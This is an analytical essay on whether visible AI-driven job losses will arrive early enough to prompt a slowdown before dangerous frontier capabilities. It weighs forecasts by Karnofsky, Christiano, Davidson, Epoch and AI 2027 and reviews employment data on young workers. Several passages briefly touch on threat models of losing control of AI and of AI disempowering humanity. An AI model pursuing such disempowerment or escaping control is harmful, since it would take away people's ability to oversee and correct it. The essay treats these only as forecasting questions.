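# Whether visible AI job losses will arrive before dangerous frontier capabilities

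## Deciding what counts as visible job losses and dangerous capabilities

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some researchers fear that later versions could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse them or because their developers lose control of them, and want governments to slow their development. Unemployment is one proposed source of the political will to do so. In this scenario, people who lose their jobs to AI get angry, and their anger leads to policy that slows frontier AI before it becomes dangerous.

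In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) argue that widespread job loss could mobilize labor movements in many countries at once and create enough pressure for an enforceable international ban on frontier AI research. They are responding to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who proposed using AI accidents as the wake-up call. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that accidents may never happen or may be too large to recover from, and that companies can pass off small ones as glitches, while mass unemployment is harder to explain away. But they also raise an obvious objection to their own plan, which is that AI systems may become dangerous long before employers use them widely enough to provoke a labor backlash. Assessing that objection requires first deciding what counts as visible job losses and what counts as dangerous capabilities.

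People who worry about engineered pandemics or runaway AI have reason to follow employment data, mainly because job losses can affect politics. Most voters will never read the results of a laboratory safety test, but they know when a neighbor is out of work. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, counts job disruption among the few effects of advanced AI that people in mainstream politics can already grasp. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates it the event most likely to break up existing political alignments and get the public involved. Another reason is that a sudden rise in unemployment could itself make catastrophe more likely, as Sterri and Skjelbred concede, by leaving more skilled people willing to do harm, feeding authoritarian politics and raising tension between states. A writer on the AI Impacts blog treats unemployment as only the most visible part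 of a much wider loss of human influence to AI.

### What a lost job looks like in the statistics

Displacement here means work lost to AI, whether an employer lays someone off or doesn't hire someone it otherwise would have. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines "displaced workers" more narrowly, as people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or their employer abolished their position or shift. That definition excludes graduates who never got a first job.

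To estimate where AI might displace workers, researchers usually start with AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks current AI could do or speed up. The most widely used scores come from a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* explains that a task scores 1 if a language model alone could double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, so a job with four equally weighted tasks that score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 has a score of 0.625.

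By the 2023 scores, 19 percent of US workers have at least half of their tasks exposed to AI, but that doesn't mean 19 percent will lose their jobs. Exposure describes what AI could do, according to *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), and leaves open whether employers adopt it and whether it replaces workers or helps them. For example, authorizing drug refills scores a full 1, yet Anthropic had not observed its model Claude doing that task. The scores also vary with the model used to produce them. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) calls them signals, not forecasts, and cites a replication that applied the 2023 rubric with three newer models and got average exposures that diverged 3.6-fold.

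Before exposure becomes displacement, employers also have to change their headcount, and new work has to fail to make up for the old. The adoption lag is the time between AI becoming able to do a task and employers changing their headcount. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to watch over them. Productivity rises, and three jobs are lost unless the savings create work elsewhere.

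The unemployment rate, where most people would look for AI job losses, can miss some of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* defines unemployed people as those who have no job, have actively looked for one in the previous four weeks and are available to start. The unemployment rate is their share of the labor force, which consists of the employed and the unemployed. The participation rate is the labor force as a share of the civilian population aged 16 and over, excluding people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. Someone who stops looking for work, or stays at university because nobody is hiring, isn't counted as unemployed and shows up only in lower participation.

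Because of that rule, a hiring freeze can leave unemployment almost unchanged. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 600 have jobs, 25 are looking for work and 375 are outside the labor force. Unemployment is 25 out of 625, or 4.0 percent. Now AI eliminates ten jobs. If employers lay off ten people who then look for work, unemployment rises to 35 out of 625, or 5.6 percent. If instead ten older workers retire, their employers leave the posts empty, and the ten graduates who would have filled them enroll in further study, unemployment is 25 out of 615, or 4.1 percent, and participation falls from 62.5 to 61.5 percent. Had all ten graduates looked for work instead, unemployment would also have reached 5.6 percent.

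Several features of the real US labor market push the same way:

- About two thirds of the people who move from having no job into a job each month come from outside the labor force, according to San Francisco Fed economists whom Conversable Economist's *The Low Hire Low Fire Economy* (2026) quotes. When hiring stops, many of the people it shuts out were never in the unemployment count.
- Workers aged 20 to 24 make up only about 9 percent of the labor force, as Atkinson and Yamco, in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, point out. Even if one in ten of them became unemployed, the national rate would rise by less than a percentage point.
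- The government's survey records an unemployed person's most recent occupation. Atkinson and Yamco give the case of a computer science graduate who never finds programming work: the survey files that person under whatever job came before, so unemployment among programmers does not rise.
- The supply of workers can fall along with demand for them. Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gave this as the reason unemployment had moved so little by December 2025, in remarks that appear in My Valley Jobs Today's *The US labor market ground to a halt in 2025* (2025).

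### How large a loss has to be

"Job losses" can mean at least three different sizes of event, and they could arrive years apart.

Measurable losses are those that only researchers can find, by comparing workers in exposed occupations with other workers in payroll records or large surveys. A common measure is the entry-level employment gap, which is how far employment of young workers in exposed occupations falls short of that of their peers in less exposed ones. The effects can be fairly small. Anthropic estimates that its own comparison would detect a difference in unemployment of roughly one percentage point between the most and least exposed workers. People don't protest over statistical estimates, so losses of this size matter to the political argument mainly as an early warning.

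Visible job losses are those that the public notices without reading research papers and blames on AI. Leicht's *AI Policy & Labor Politics* points out that people can tell when they or someone close to them loses a job, and that the media report unemployment figures heavily. Layoffs therefore become visible quickly. A hiring freeze takes longer to notice, because a family sees only a daughter's unanswered applications and has no obvious way of knowing whether AI is the reason. Economists also have trouble identifying the cause, since new entrants struggle whenever firms neither hire nor fire much. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) favors the business cycle as the explanation. Employers may also cite AI for cuts they would have made anyway, in which case the public would see AI job losses that are larger than the actual displacement.

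Election-moving job losses are large enough to change who wins. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* estimates that a real backlash would start once unemployment had risen two percentage points and there was a clear story that AI was to blame, though it describes the number as speculative. The essay's definition of backlash is more useful than its number. It requires concrete demands for punitive policy, so a poll in which most people say they are worried does not count.

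Job losses can be highly visible and still be too small to move an election. Anthropic imagines a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers doubles from 3 to 6 percent. That would dominate the news, but it would raise the national rate by only about three quarters of a point, well under half the threshold in the Free Systems essay.

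The speed of job losses matters as well as their number. Sterri and Skjelbred think that gradual displacement may never mobilize anyone, because new work has time to appear, governments can offer small concessions, and people who lose their jobs one at a time tend to blame themselves for not retraining. If they are right, losing a million jobs in one year could provoke a political reaction that losing the same number over ten years would not.

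### Which capability the slowdown is meant to forestall

A dangerous capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own policy or outside experts call for stronger safeguards. The abilities people have in mind fall into three groups, and the case for slowing down differs for each.

Serious misuse covers AI that gives real help to someone attempting a cyberattack or building a biological or chemical weapon. The danger comes from the user, so it depends heavily on who has access. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire writes that AI tools are already better than the best security professionals at finding critical flaws in secure software, and that they can already guide someone with no biology training through engineering a dangerous virus. He adds that leading US developers have held back their most advanced models for fear of such uses, though no law requires them to.

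AI R&D acceleration is the factor by which AI speeds up the development of better AI. At a factor of two, developers make two years of progress in one. People still choose the research directions and check the results, and there need not be any new weapon. The harm is that everyone else, including safety testers and legislators, has half as long to react. Any date for "substantial" acceleration must specify the factor, since a factor of 1.3 could arrive years before a factor of ten.

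Full automation of AI research means that AI systems do the whole job, from picking the questions to building the next model, with little or no human work. This may lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a more capable successor. Tawil reports the idea that automated research could produce advances that compound quickly, but labels it speculation. Many of the most serious warnings about losing control of AI are still based on this prospect, because the pace of progress would no longer depend on how fast human researchers can work.

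A slowdown, meaning a deliberate limit on the pace of frontier AI development, can therefore come too late for some dangerous capabilities but in time for others. If a model that can help design a pathogen is already in circulation, limiting new models does not remove it. The limit could still prevent the full automation of AI research and keep the next generation of models from being more useful to an attacker than the present one.

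### The timing condition

The claim that job losses will slow AI in time comes down to an inequality. Let *J* be the date on which job losses become visible, *L* the policy lag, which is the time from visible losses to a binding government response, and *C* the date on which the capability in question arrives. The claim holds only if

*J* + *L* < *C*.

*J* already includes the adoption lag, because losses cannot become visible until employers act. In the inequality, the policy lag ends only when a response limits frontier development. A law that protects call-center staff from replacement would be a binding response to job losses, and it might satisfy many voters, but it would restrict the use of AI without limiting its development. Sterri and Skjelbred make this point about bans on deployment, which they expect would do little to stop investors from funding research into more powerful systems.

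Suppose, for illustration, that job losses become visible in January 2028, a binding limit on AI development takes effect 18 months later, and AI research becomes fully automatic in January 2030. The limit then arrives in July 2029, six months before AI research is fully automatic. The table shows how this result changes when one definition changes and the 18-month delay stays the same.

| Job losses that start the clock | Limit takes effect | Capability to forestall | Result |
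|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, January 2028 | July 2029 | Full automation, January 2030 | Six months early |
| Visible, January 2028 | July 2029 | Substantial acceleration, January 2029 | Six months late |
| Election-moving, January 2029 | July 2030 | Full automation, January 2030 | Six months late |

All three rows describe the same imaginary world. Two people could agree on every date in it and still disagree about whether the backlash comes in time, because one is thinking of layoffs in the news and the other of a lost election. The fixed lag is a simplification, since a legislature might act faster after a shock that moves an election than after a few bad headlines. In the last row, the legislature would have to act in under a year for the backlash to come in time.

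Forecasts of *J*, *L* and *C* are ranges rather than single dates, so the question is how likely the inequality is to hold. The ranges also don't move independently. A jump in what AI can do would probably bring job losses forward, which helps the claim, but it would also bring dangerous capabilities forward, while the time a legislature needs to pass a law might hardly change.

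## Weighing the arguments about which should come first

People were arguing about which of these events would come first long before anyone could measure either. Their arguments depend on which kinds of work are hardest for AI and how quickly organizations adopt new tools, so readers can judge them without deciding when either event will happen. Some people conclude that dangerous AI is likely to arrive before serious unemployment, and others that the economy will be in upheaval well before dangerous AI arrives.

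### Replacing every job may take more than replacing researchers

Holden Karnofsky argues in *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI* that AI could easily cause a catastrophe before it causes lasting unemployment, the reverse of the order many people expect. He observes that people who lose a job to a machine normally find another. If trucks drove themselves, more than three million American drivers would need new work, but they would find it, as workers have through centuries of automation. To keep them out of work for good, AI would have to beat them at essentially every task anyone would pay for, including caring for the elderly, doing intricate manual work, interviewing neighbors for a survey and perhaps working on small picturesque farms. Such jobs might even pay well, because a richer society would have more money to spend on things only people could do.

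AI that could do all of this would need language, logic, fine motor control and social skills. Karnofsky suspects that such a system would not be far from one that could do everything today's successful scientists and engineers do, which he thinks could transform the world or end human life. He sees "a solid chance" that the second system comes first, because automating science might not require motor control or social skills. In his view, people who expect AI to replace low-skilled workers decades before high-skilled ones are assuming that the same things are difficult for machines as for humans.

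These arguments concern lasting unemployment. Karnofsky sets temporary unemployment aside in a parenthesis, saying he sees no reason to think it would differ much from everyday job destruction and creation. That parenthesis matters more to the political question than the rest of the essay, because job losses don't have to be permanent to be visible. A paralegal who loses her job and becomes a carer eight months later no longer counts as unemployed, but she may still be angry at the next election about losing her old job.

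The speed of temporary job losses determines whether they differ from ordinary turnover. Suppose automation eliminates three million driving jobs and every driver finds other work after six months. The US labor force is about 170 million people. If the jobs disappear evenly over ten years, about 150,000 drivers are between jobs at any time, which adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment. If they disappear evenly over one year, the peak is 1.5 million, which adds 0.9 points. If they disappear within three months, all three million drivers are out of work at once, which adds about 1.8 points. That is close to the two-point rise that would start a real backlash, according to a guess in the Free Systems essay. Nobody in this example is permanently unemployed, so Karnofsky could be right about lasting unemployment even if job losses upended an election.

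Karnofsky's argument also considers a very advanced danger, AI that automates all of science, which is among the last and hardest capabilities that a slowdown might forestall. Helping with a cyberattack requires much less capability, so the case that danger will arrive before visible job losses is stronger for serious misuse than the one he makes.

A rise in long-term unemployment among people displaced by AI would count against his argument if it came while developers still needed human scientists, because it would show that displaced workers can fail to find new jobs long before AI can do everything. His argument would also be weaker if robots took over the work in care homes and on building sites before AI could run a research project. A burst of layoffs would not count against it, since he has already set that aside.

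### Weaker AI should disrupt the economy first

The best-known case for the opposite order comes from "Takeoff Speeds", a 2018 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an abrupt takeoff, answered the essay passage by passage in a written discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. In his view, that AI would already transform the world, affecting economic growth and military power nearly as much as the better one would. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world where strange things were already happening and, he wrote, "probably everyone is already freaking out".

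Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It currently doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is growth of just under 3 percent a year, compared with about 19 percent for a four-year doubling.

Yudkowsky grants the first premise but thinks the second doesn't follow. A forerunner can contain nearly all the technology of its successor and still have almost no effect on the world. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of the impact. Christiano had anticipated this example in his essay. He argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers deliberately aim for it, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky considers that a guess about an unknown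 curve. He adds that regulation can keep a capable system from being used. An AI that drives well can't go on the road until officials allow it, and cutting vaccine design from a day to an hour saves little when approval takes most of the time.

For jobs, the objection about regulation is more serious than the one about chimpanzees. Developers sell their intermediate models, so these models clearly have some use. But whether employers change their headcount because of them before much stronger models exist depends on institutions as well as technology. World output is also a poor proxy for employment, since unemployment could rise by two percentage points in an economy growing at 3 percent, while an economy growing at 19 percent might have work for everybody.

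On the policy lag, Yudkowsky also argues that even if everyone panics, they may not do what people worried about AI want. His example is Covid, which alarmed the whole world while regulators kept to their leisurely pace and governments did not rush to build more vaccine factories.

If AI outperformed specialists at research and employment and growth elsewhere still stayed on trend for several years, that would be evidence against Christiano's view. A short delay would not be, because even on his view employers would need some time to adopt the AI.

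#### How long the period in between might last

If weaker AI causes disruption first, the political argument still depends on there being enough time between the disruption and the danger. Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated the length of a similar interval. It starts when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that an organization could make the necessary changes within a year if it made them a priority. World output is about $100 trillion a year and half of that goes to labor, so at the starting point, with AI doing a fifth of the work, it could add about $10 trillion a year if everyone used it wherever it was profitable.

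Davidson estimates the interval from how much more "effective compute" developers need to train the stronger AI and how fast effective compute grows in the largest training runs. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess is that developers need 10,000 times as much, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In his simplest version, effective compute roughly triples each year with human effort alone, so closing the gap takes eight years. A fuller treatment of human investment, with more bottlenecks, gives twelve years. The estimate falls to five years when he includes AI's help with the research. When Davidson runs the model many times with different inputs, the median is about three years. The interval is shorter than ten months in a tenth of the runs and longer than twelve years in another tenth.

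These figures describe what AI could do, and the model leaves out the lag before anyone uses it. Davidson discusses that lag in a post with the same title as the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. If AI stays under human control, he expects its use to take about ten years to grow from 20 percent of economic tasks to more than 95 percent. New technologies usually spread slowly, workers facing replacement will try to block them, and people will hesitate to hand important decisions to machines.

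The two estimates together give a rough idea of how much displacement might precede full automation. Suppose, generously, that employers already use AI for 20 percent of tasks on the day it becomes able to do that many, and that use then grows evenly for ten years. Three years later, when AI can do every cognitive task, employers are using it for about 43 percent of them. If they start two years late, the figure is about 28 percent. Either would change the labor market enormously, and almost everyone would notice. On Davidson's central estimates, visible job losses do come before full automation, but they leave only between one and three years for legislation.

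AI R&D acceleration comes earlier. Davidson expects that by the time AI can automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks in the economy, it will have automated between 20 and 40 percent of those in AI research, making research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. Someone who wants to prevent even that much acceleration can't wait for large-scale job displacement.

Davidson also estimates about a 15 percent chance that some AI system could disempower humanity before AI adds $3 trillion a year to the world economy, though he calls the number especially shaky. In that case, economic disruption would provide little warning. Three trillion dollars corresponds to automating about 6 percent of cognitive tasks, and he expects a system that dangerous to be capable of more than 60 percent. The remaining 85 percent probability is only mildly reassuring, because it includes scenarios in which AI passes the $3 trillion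 mark just a few months before the danger arrives, or adds a lot to output without putting many people out of work.

Davidson's short interval depends on AI speeding up its own development. If AI took over a growing share of the work at leading developers but new models came no sooner, his figure of three years would look too low, and there would be more time for a political response. If AI could do half of all cognitive work but employers used it for almost none, his expectation that economic disruption will come first would look doubtful.

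#### The money is in ordinary jobs

*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025 by the research institute Epoch AI, gives an economic reason to expect job losses first. Research and development contributes less to growth than people suppose. US labor productivity rose by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. Epoch attributes about 0.2 percentage points of that to private research and about 0.4 points, roughly a fifth of the growth, to private and public research combined. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. A company that wants to make money from AI should therefore automate ordinary work.

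Epoch also thinks that researchers are harder to replace than they seem. Its staff reviewed 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for six, including only one of the five most important. The other four involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and planning long studies. By the time AI can do all of that, it should be able to do most other jobs too. Epoch therefore expects several waves of disruptive automation, and a profound shift in public opinion, before AI causes explosive growth or similarly drastic changes.

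The argument about value is better evidence about where the revenue will come from than about what will happen first. Companies don't have to automate tasks in order of their value to the whole economy. Epoch notes that a firm usually captures little of the benefit of its own research, which weakens the incentive to automate it. But an AI developer that speeds up its research gets a better model than its competitors have. The example of the medical scientist also doesn't apply well to AI researchers, who work mostly at computers and run their experiments on them instead of handling tissue samples. They still need judgment and the ability to carry a long project through.

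For AI research, Epoch relies instead on a shortage of computing power. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so adding AI researchers without more chips eventually stops helping. How soon depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarce input caps output. Epoch cites an estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing and admits that nobody has a good estimate for AI research.

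Research could still speed up a great deal under that ceiling. In the standard formula, with an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weight on researchers and chips, an unlimited supply of AI researchers using the same chips could raise research output about fivefold. Even if Epoch is right that automating AI research won't set off runaway growth, legislators would still have far less time to react.

Epoch AI's prediction would be wrong if an AI developer automated most of its own research while employment in ordinary office jobs barely changed. It would gain support if AI sales to banks, retailers and call centers kept growing for a long time while human researchers still did the hard parts of AI development.

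### Developers can use a model before anyone else does

Christiano and Epoch both assume that AI reaches the wider economy roughly as it improves. But a developer can use a new model for its own research before selling it, build a better model with the results, and then do the same with that one. Employers elsewhere would still be deciding how to use a product two generations old. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky imagined a similar case, in which DeepMind uses an AI internally to help build smaller AIs and then has the next generation work on itself.

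Laboratories may also have a financial motive to delay selling their best systems. Davidson points out that a laboratory that believes it can automate AI research may prefer to keep improving its best system, at least until further improvement becomes difficult. He expects the use of AI within AI research to keep up fairly closely with AI's capabilities, even while the rest of the economy falls behind.

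A few thousand researchers can adopt a tool faster than an economy can. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* observes that organizations need years to fit a new technology into their work, and that sensitive tasks require trust, which takes time to build. Electricity took decades to show its full effect because businesses had to redesign their warehouses and processes around it. An AI laboratory has much less to redesign because its work is already on computers, and its researchers can ask the colleagues who built the model to fix it. It also doesn't have to negotiate a purchase or wait for a regulator. Its mistakes do less harm too, since bad code usually fails a test or spoils an experiment, while a hospital that relies on a bad diagnosis may kill someone.

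If AI makes a laboratory's researchers twice as productive, the laboratory may keep them all and hire more. Research could therefore become several times faster without any job losses appearing in employment statistics.

But training frontier models is expensive, and investors want to see revenue. Davidson expects even a laboratory that puts research first to pursue the easiest commercial uses, and other companies may specialize in selling AI to everyone else. A developer that keeps its best model private also risks losing customers to a rival that releases its own.

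However, when developers hold back a model for fear of misuse, as McGuire says some already have, they also delay any job losses it would have caused, while their own researchers can keep using it. The precaution is sensible because it keeps the model from attackers, but it may also give the public less warning of another danger.

The internal-use argument would look weak if developers released every model within weeks of finishing it, or if their staff had private use of the best models for a year or two and research went no faster. Outsiders can often see when a company releases a model, but they usually depend on the company to learn how long its staff have used it and how much it has helped.

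### The order of events in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario built around internal use. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI for AI research. The table shows how fast OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress, compared with what its researchers would manage without AI, alongside what happens to jobs and the public.

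| Period in the scenario | Speed of algorithmic progress | Jobs and public access |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times | Some people automate routine parts of their jobs |
| Late 2026 | About 2 times | AI takes some jobs and creates others; the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil; 10,000 people protest in Washington |
| January 2027 | 3 times | OpenBrain keeps its new model, Agent-2, for internal use |
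| March 2027 | 4 times | Agent-3, also internal, codes better than any human |

In the scenario, the first visible job losses come only a few months before the superhuman coder. If the protest is in December 2026, a government has three months to respond before coding is fully automated. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the scenario's co-authors, places superintelligence in early 2028, a little over a year after the protest. Most of the economy is automated only around 2029, "over public objections". The job losses that could plausibly decide an election therefore come after the capability that a slowdown was supposed to prevent.

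The job losses of late 2026 are also unlikely to provoke a backlash. Junior programmers are struggling, but people who can manage teams of AI systems earn a great deal, and the stock market has risen by 30 percent over the year. When the US government steps in, in February 2027, officials are interested in Agent-2's ability to attack computer networks, not in employment. After China steals the model, they tighten security around the company. The theft also strengthens their sense of an arms race, which gives them a reason to go faster.

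A scenario is not evidence that events will happen in this order. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published, they chose 2027 as the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later, and they thought progress during that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they described. In July 2025 they pushed back their median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. If the scenario's coder arrived in September 2028 instead of March 2027 and the protest stayed where it is, a government would have 21 months between the two instead of three. But the protest should probably move later too, because slower AI progress would also delay some of the job losses.

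The scenario's order would be wrong if heavy job losses spread well beyond software while AI developers still relied on people for most of their research. Those losses would also strengthen the political case for a slowdown. The scenario would be wrong in the other direction if junior programmers kept finding work while research at the leading AI developers ran at two or three times its old speed. The public would then have even less warning than the scenario describes.

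Davidson's model and *AI 2027* use very different methods but produce much the same sequence. AI research speeds up somewhat, then the first noticeable job displacement occurs, then AI becomes able to do all cognitive work, and employers replace most of their staff only after that. The main difference is the time between the first noticeable displacement and AI that can do all cognitive work, which is a few years in Davidson's median and a little over one year in *AI 2027*. How much of that time is available for a political response depends on how soon employers begin to cut jobs or stop hiring.

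## Measuring the jobs lost to AI so far

As of early December 2026, the clearest sign of AI displacement in the United States is a shortfall in employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of the shortfall AI has caused, and about whether it is as large nationwide as in the payroll records that show it most clearly. Employers have also blamed AI for many layoffs, but far too few to affect the national unemployment rate, which is low.

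### The gap among workers aged 22 to 25

Much of the debate concerns a single study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which tracks workers through the records of ADP, a payroll company whose clients have more than 26 million American employees. The first version came out in August 2025 and a revised one in August 2026. The study includes only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that ADP gaining or losing clients doesn't look like a change in employment. That leaves between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, enough to track people of a particular age in a particular kind of job, which government surveys are usually too small to do.

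The paper sorts occupations into fifths by AI exposure, using the 2023 scores from Eloundou and colleagues, and workers into six age groups. It compares each group's headcount with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10 percent. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. There would have been 110 if employment in those jobs had grown as fast as in the rest. The paper reports an entry-level employment gap of 19 percent because 89 is 19 percent less than 110. About half of the gap comes from the fall in exposed employment, and the rest comes from the lack of growth.

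Experienced workers have no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Among workers of all ages, employment rose by about 6 percent across the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth. The paper's first listed finding is that there is no visible sign of widespread, economy-wide displacement.

Measured the same way both times, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. The first version of the study reported a decline of 13 percent, but that figure came from a different calculation, so comparing it with the 19 percent would overstate the growth.

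The earlier calculation adjusted for firm-level shocks. For example, if a struggling software company stops all hiring, young people in exposed jobs will suffer most because they are the people it usually hires, but AI may have nothing to do with it. The calculation therefore compared exposure groups within the same firm in the same month, so that a company-wide freeze cancels out.

That calculation has become less reliable. The revised paper uses a better method of matching job titles to occupations and fills in missing ones. With the original rules for choosing firms, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth is now about 5 percent, less than half the original estimate and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the next most exposed fifth it is still about 12 percent. Looser rules give declines of about 7 and 11 percent, both statistically significant. The smaller decline in the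 most exposed occupations is awkward for the AI explanation, although the exposure scores are rough and the difference may not mean much. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that the estimates' sensitivity to method raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI has caused.

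#### Fewer hires, not more layoffs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined whether young workers had left exposed jobs or employers had hired fewer of them. They counted a hire whenever a worker appeared at a firm that hadn't employed them the month before, and a separation whenever a worker no longer appeared at a firm that had. Both rates have fallen since 2022 for every age group. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, whereas a wave of layoffs would have produced the opposite pattern. The employment gap between these occupations opened because employers cut their hiring of young people more sharply in exposed jobs.

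This may not be true everywhere. A study of unemployment insurance claims in California, by Hyman and colleagues, found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with college degrees. But if the ADP pattern is typical, most displacement so far has taken the form hardest for the public to notice.

Employers also seem to be changing what they ask for. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, sampled 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and used a language model to estimate how much of each job's work AI could speed up. Average exposure by this measure was lower after the third quarter of 2023. About 52 percent of the decline came from employers shifting their advertising away from exposed jobs, and about 39 percent from changes to the tasks within similar jobs. Both kinds of change mattered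 for junior jobs. The study can't rule out that employers would have made some of these changes without AI, since a slump in technology hiring would also shift advertising away from exposed jobs.

#### The evidence that points to AI

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people bring to Claude, and on whether they hand the task over (automation) or work on it with the model (collaboration). Brynjolfsson and colleagues use this data to compare employment in occupations where people mostly automate tasks with those where they mostly collaborate. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in an occupation one standard deviation higher on the automation measure. The difference was about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. Collaborative use was not associated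 with a decline among young workers, and was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40.

One possible reason is that AI is better at what people learn from books than at what they learn on the job. New graduates have mostly the first kind of knowledge. In the paper's data, young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on formal, written-down knowledge, though this pattern is no longer significant after controlling for education.

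The geographic pattern also fits the AI explanation. In the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 percent. The decline was smallest in the states where people use it least. But the states with the heaviest use may also have many technology companies, which had other reasons to stop hiring.

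Pay has barely diverged, but demand for young workers may still have fallen. Employers rarely cut salaries in the short run, and ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses and shares.

### Other explanations for the gap

The paper calls its results descriptive and doesn't claim to show that AI caused the gap. The revision tests several other explanations, the simplest of which is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped hiring. It provides good evidence against this explanation, because leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the gap and leaving out technology firms shrinks it only slightly.

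Other adjustments matter more. The table shows, in percentage points, how far young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth after each adjustment. The two columns cover firms with continuous records since 2018 and since 2021.

| Adjustment | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
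| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three together | 8.0 | 5.1 |

#### Education

Accounting for education cuts the gap by half or more, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically significant in either sample. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared, so employers might be avoiding them for reasons unrelated to AI.

The two explanations are hard to separate because the jobs most exposed to AI are also the ones that graduates do. Graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. The paper therefore treats the estimates with and without the adjustment as the two ends of a range.

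One result supports AI over the pandemic as the explanation. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and rose in the least exposed, and the divergence extends to workers as old as 30. Poor university preparation can't easily explain that. But the revision has not ruled out the education objection, and the true effect of AI could be less than half the 19 percent figure.

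#### Trouble that began before ChatGPT

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) argues that the timing of job losses in AI-exposed occupations counts against AI as the cause. It combines monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 with employment figures to estimate how likely workers in 22 broad occupational groups are to be claiming benefits. That risk is normally 20 to 80 percent lower in highly exposed occupations, such as computing, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and has disappeared in some quarters since 2023. But risk in the exposed occupations leveled off after the release, when an AI effect should have been growing.

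The narrowing follows interest rates closely. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and Frank and colleagues find that once they allow exposed occupations to respond to interest rates, exposure after ChatGPT's release adds almost no explanatory power. When they leave interest rates out, ChatGPT appears to have had a large effect. A researcher who only compares the years before and after November 2022 could therefore blame AI for the effects of higher interest rates.

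The paper's evidence on new graduates comes from 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward were less likely than earlier classes to go into exposed jobs, and this decline too began before ChatGPT's release. The paper also uses university syllabi to compare graduates by what they studied. Those whose courses covered more of the work that language models can do found jobs faster after ChatGPT's release, and earned more if they went into highly exposed occupations. These results are evidence against a collapse in demand for their skills.

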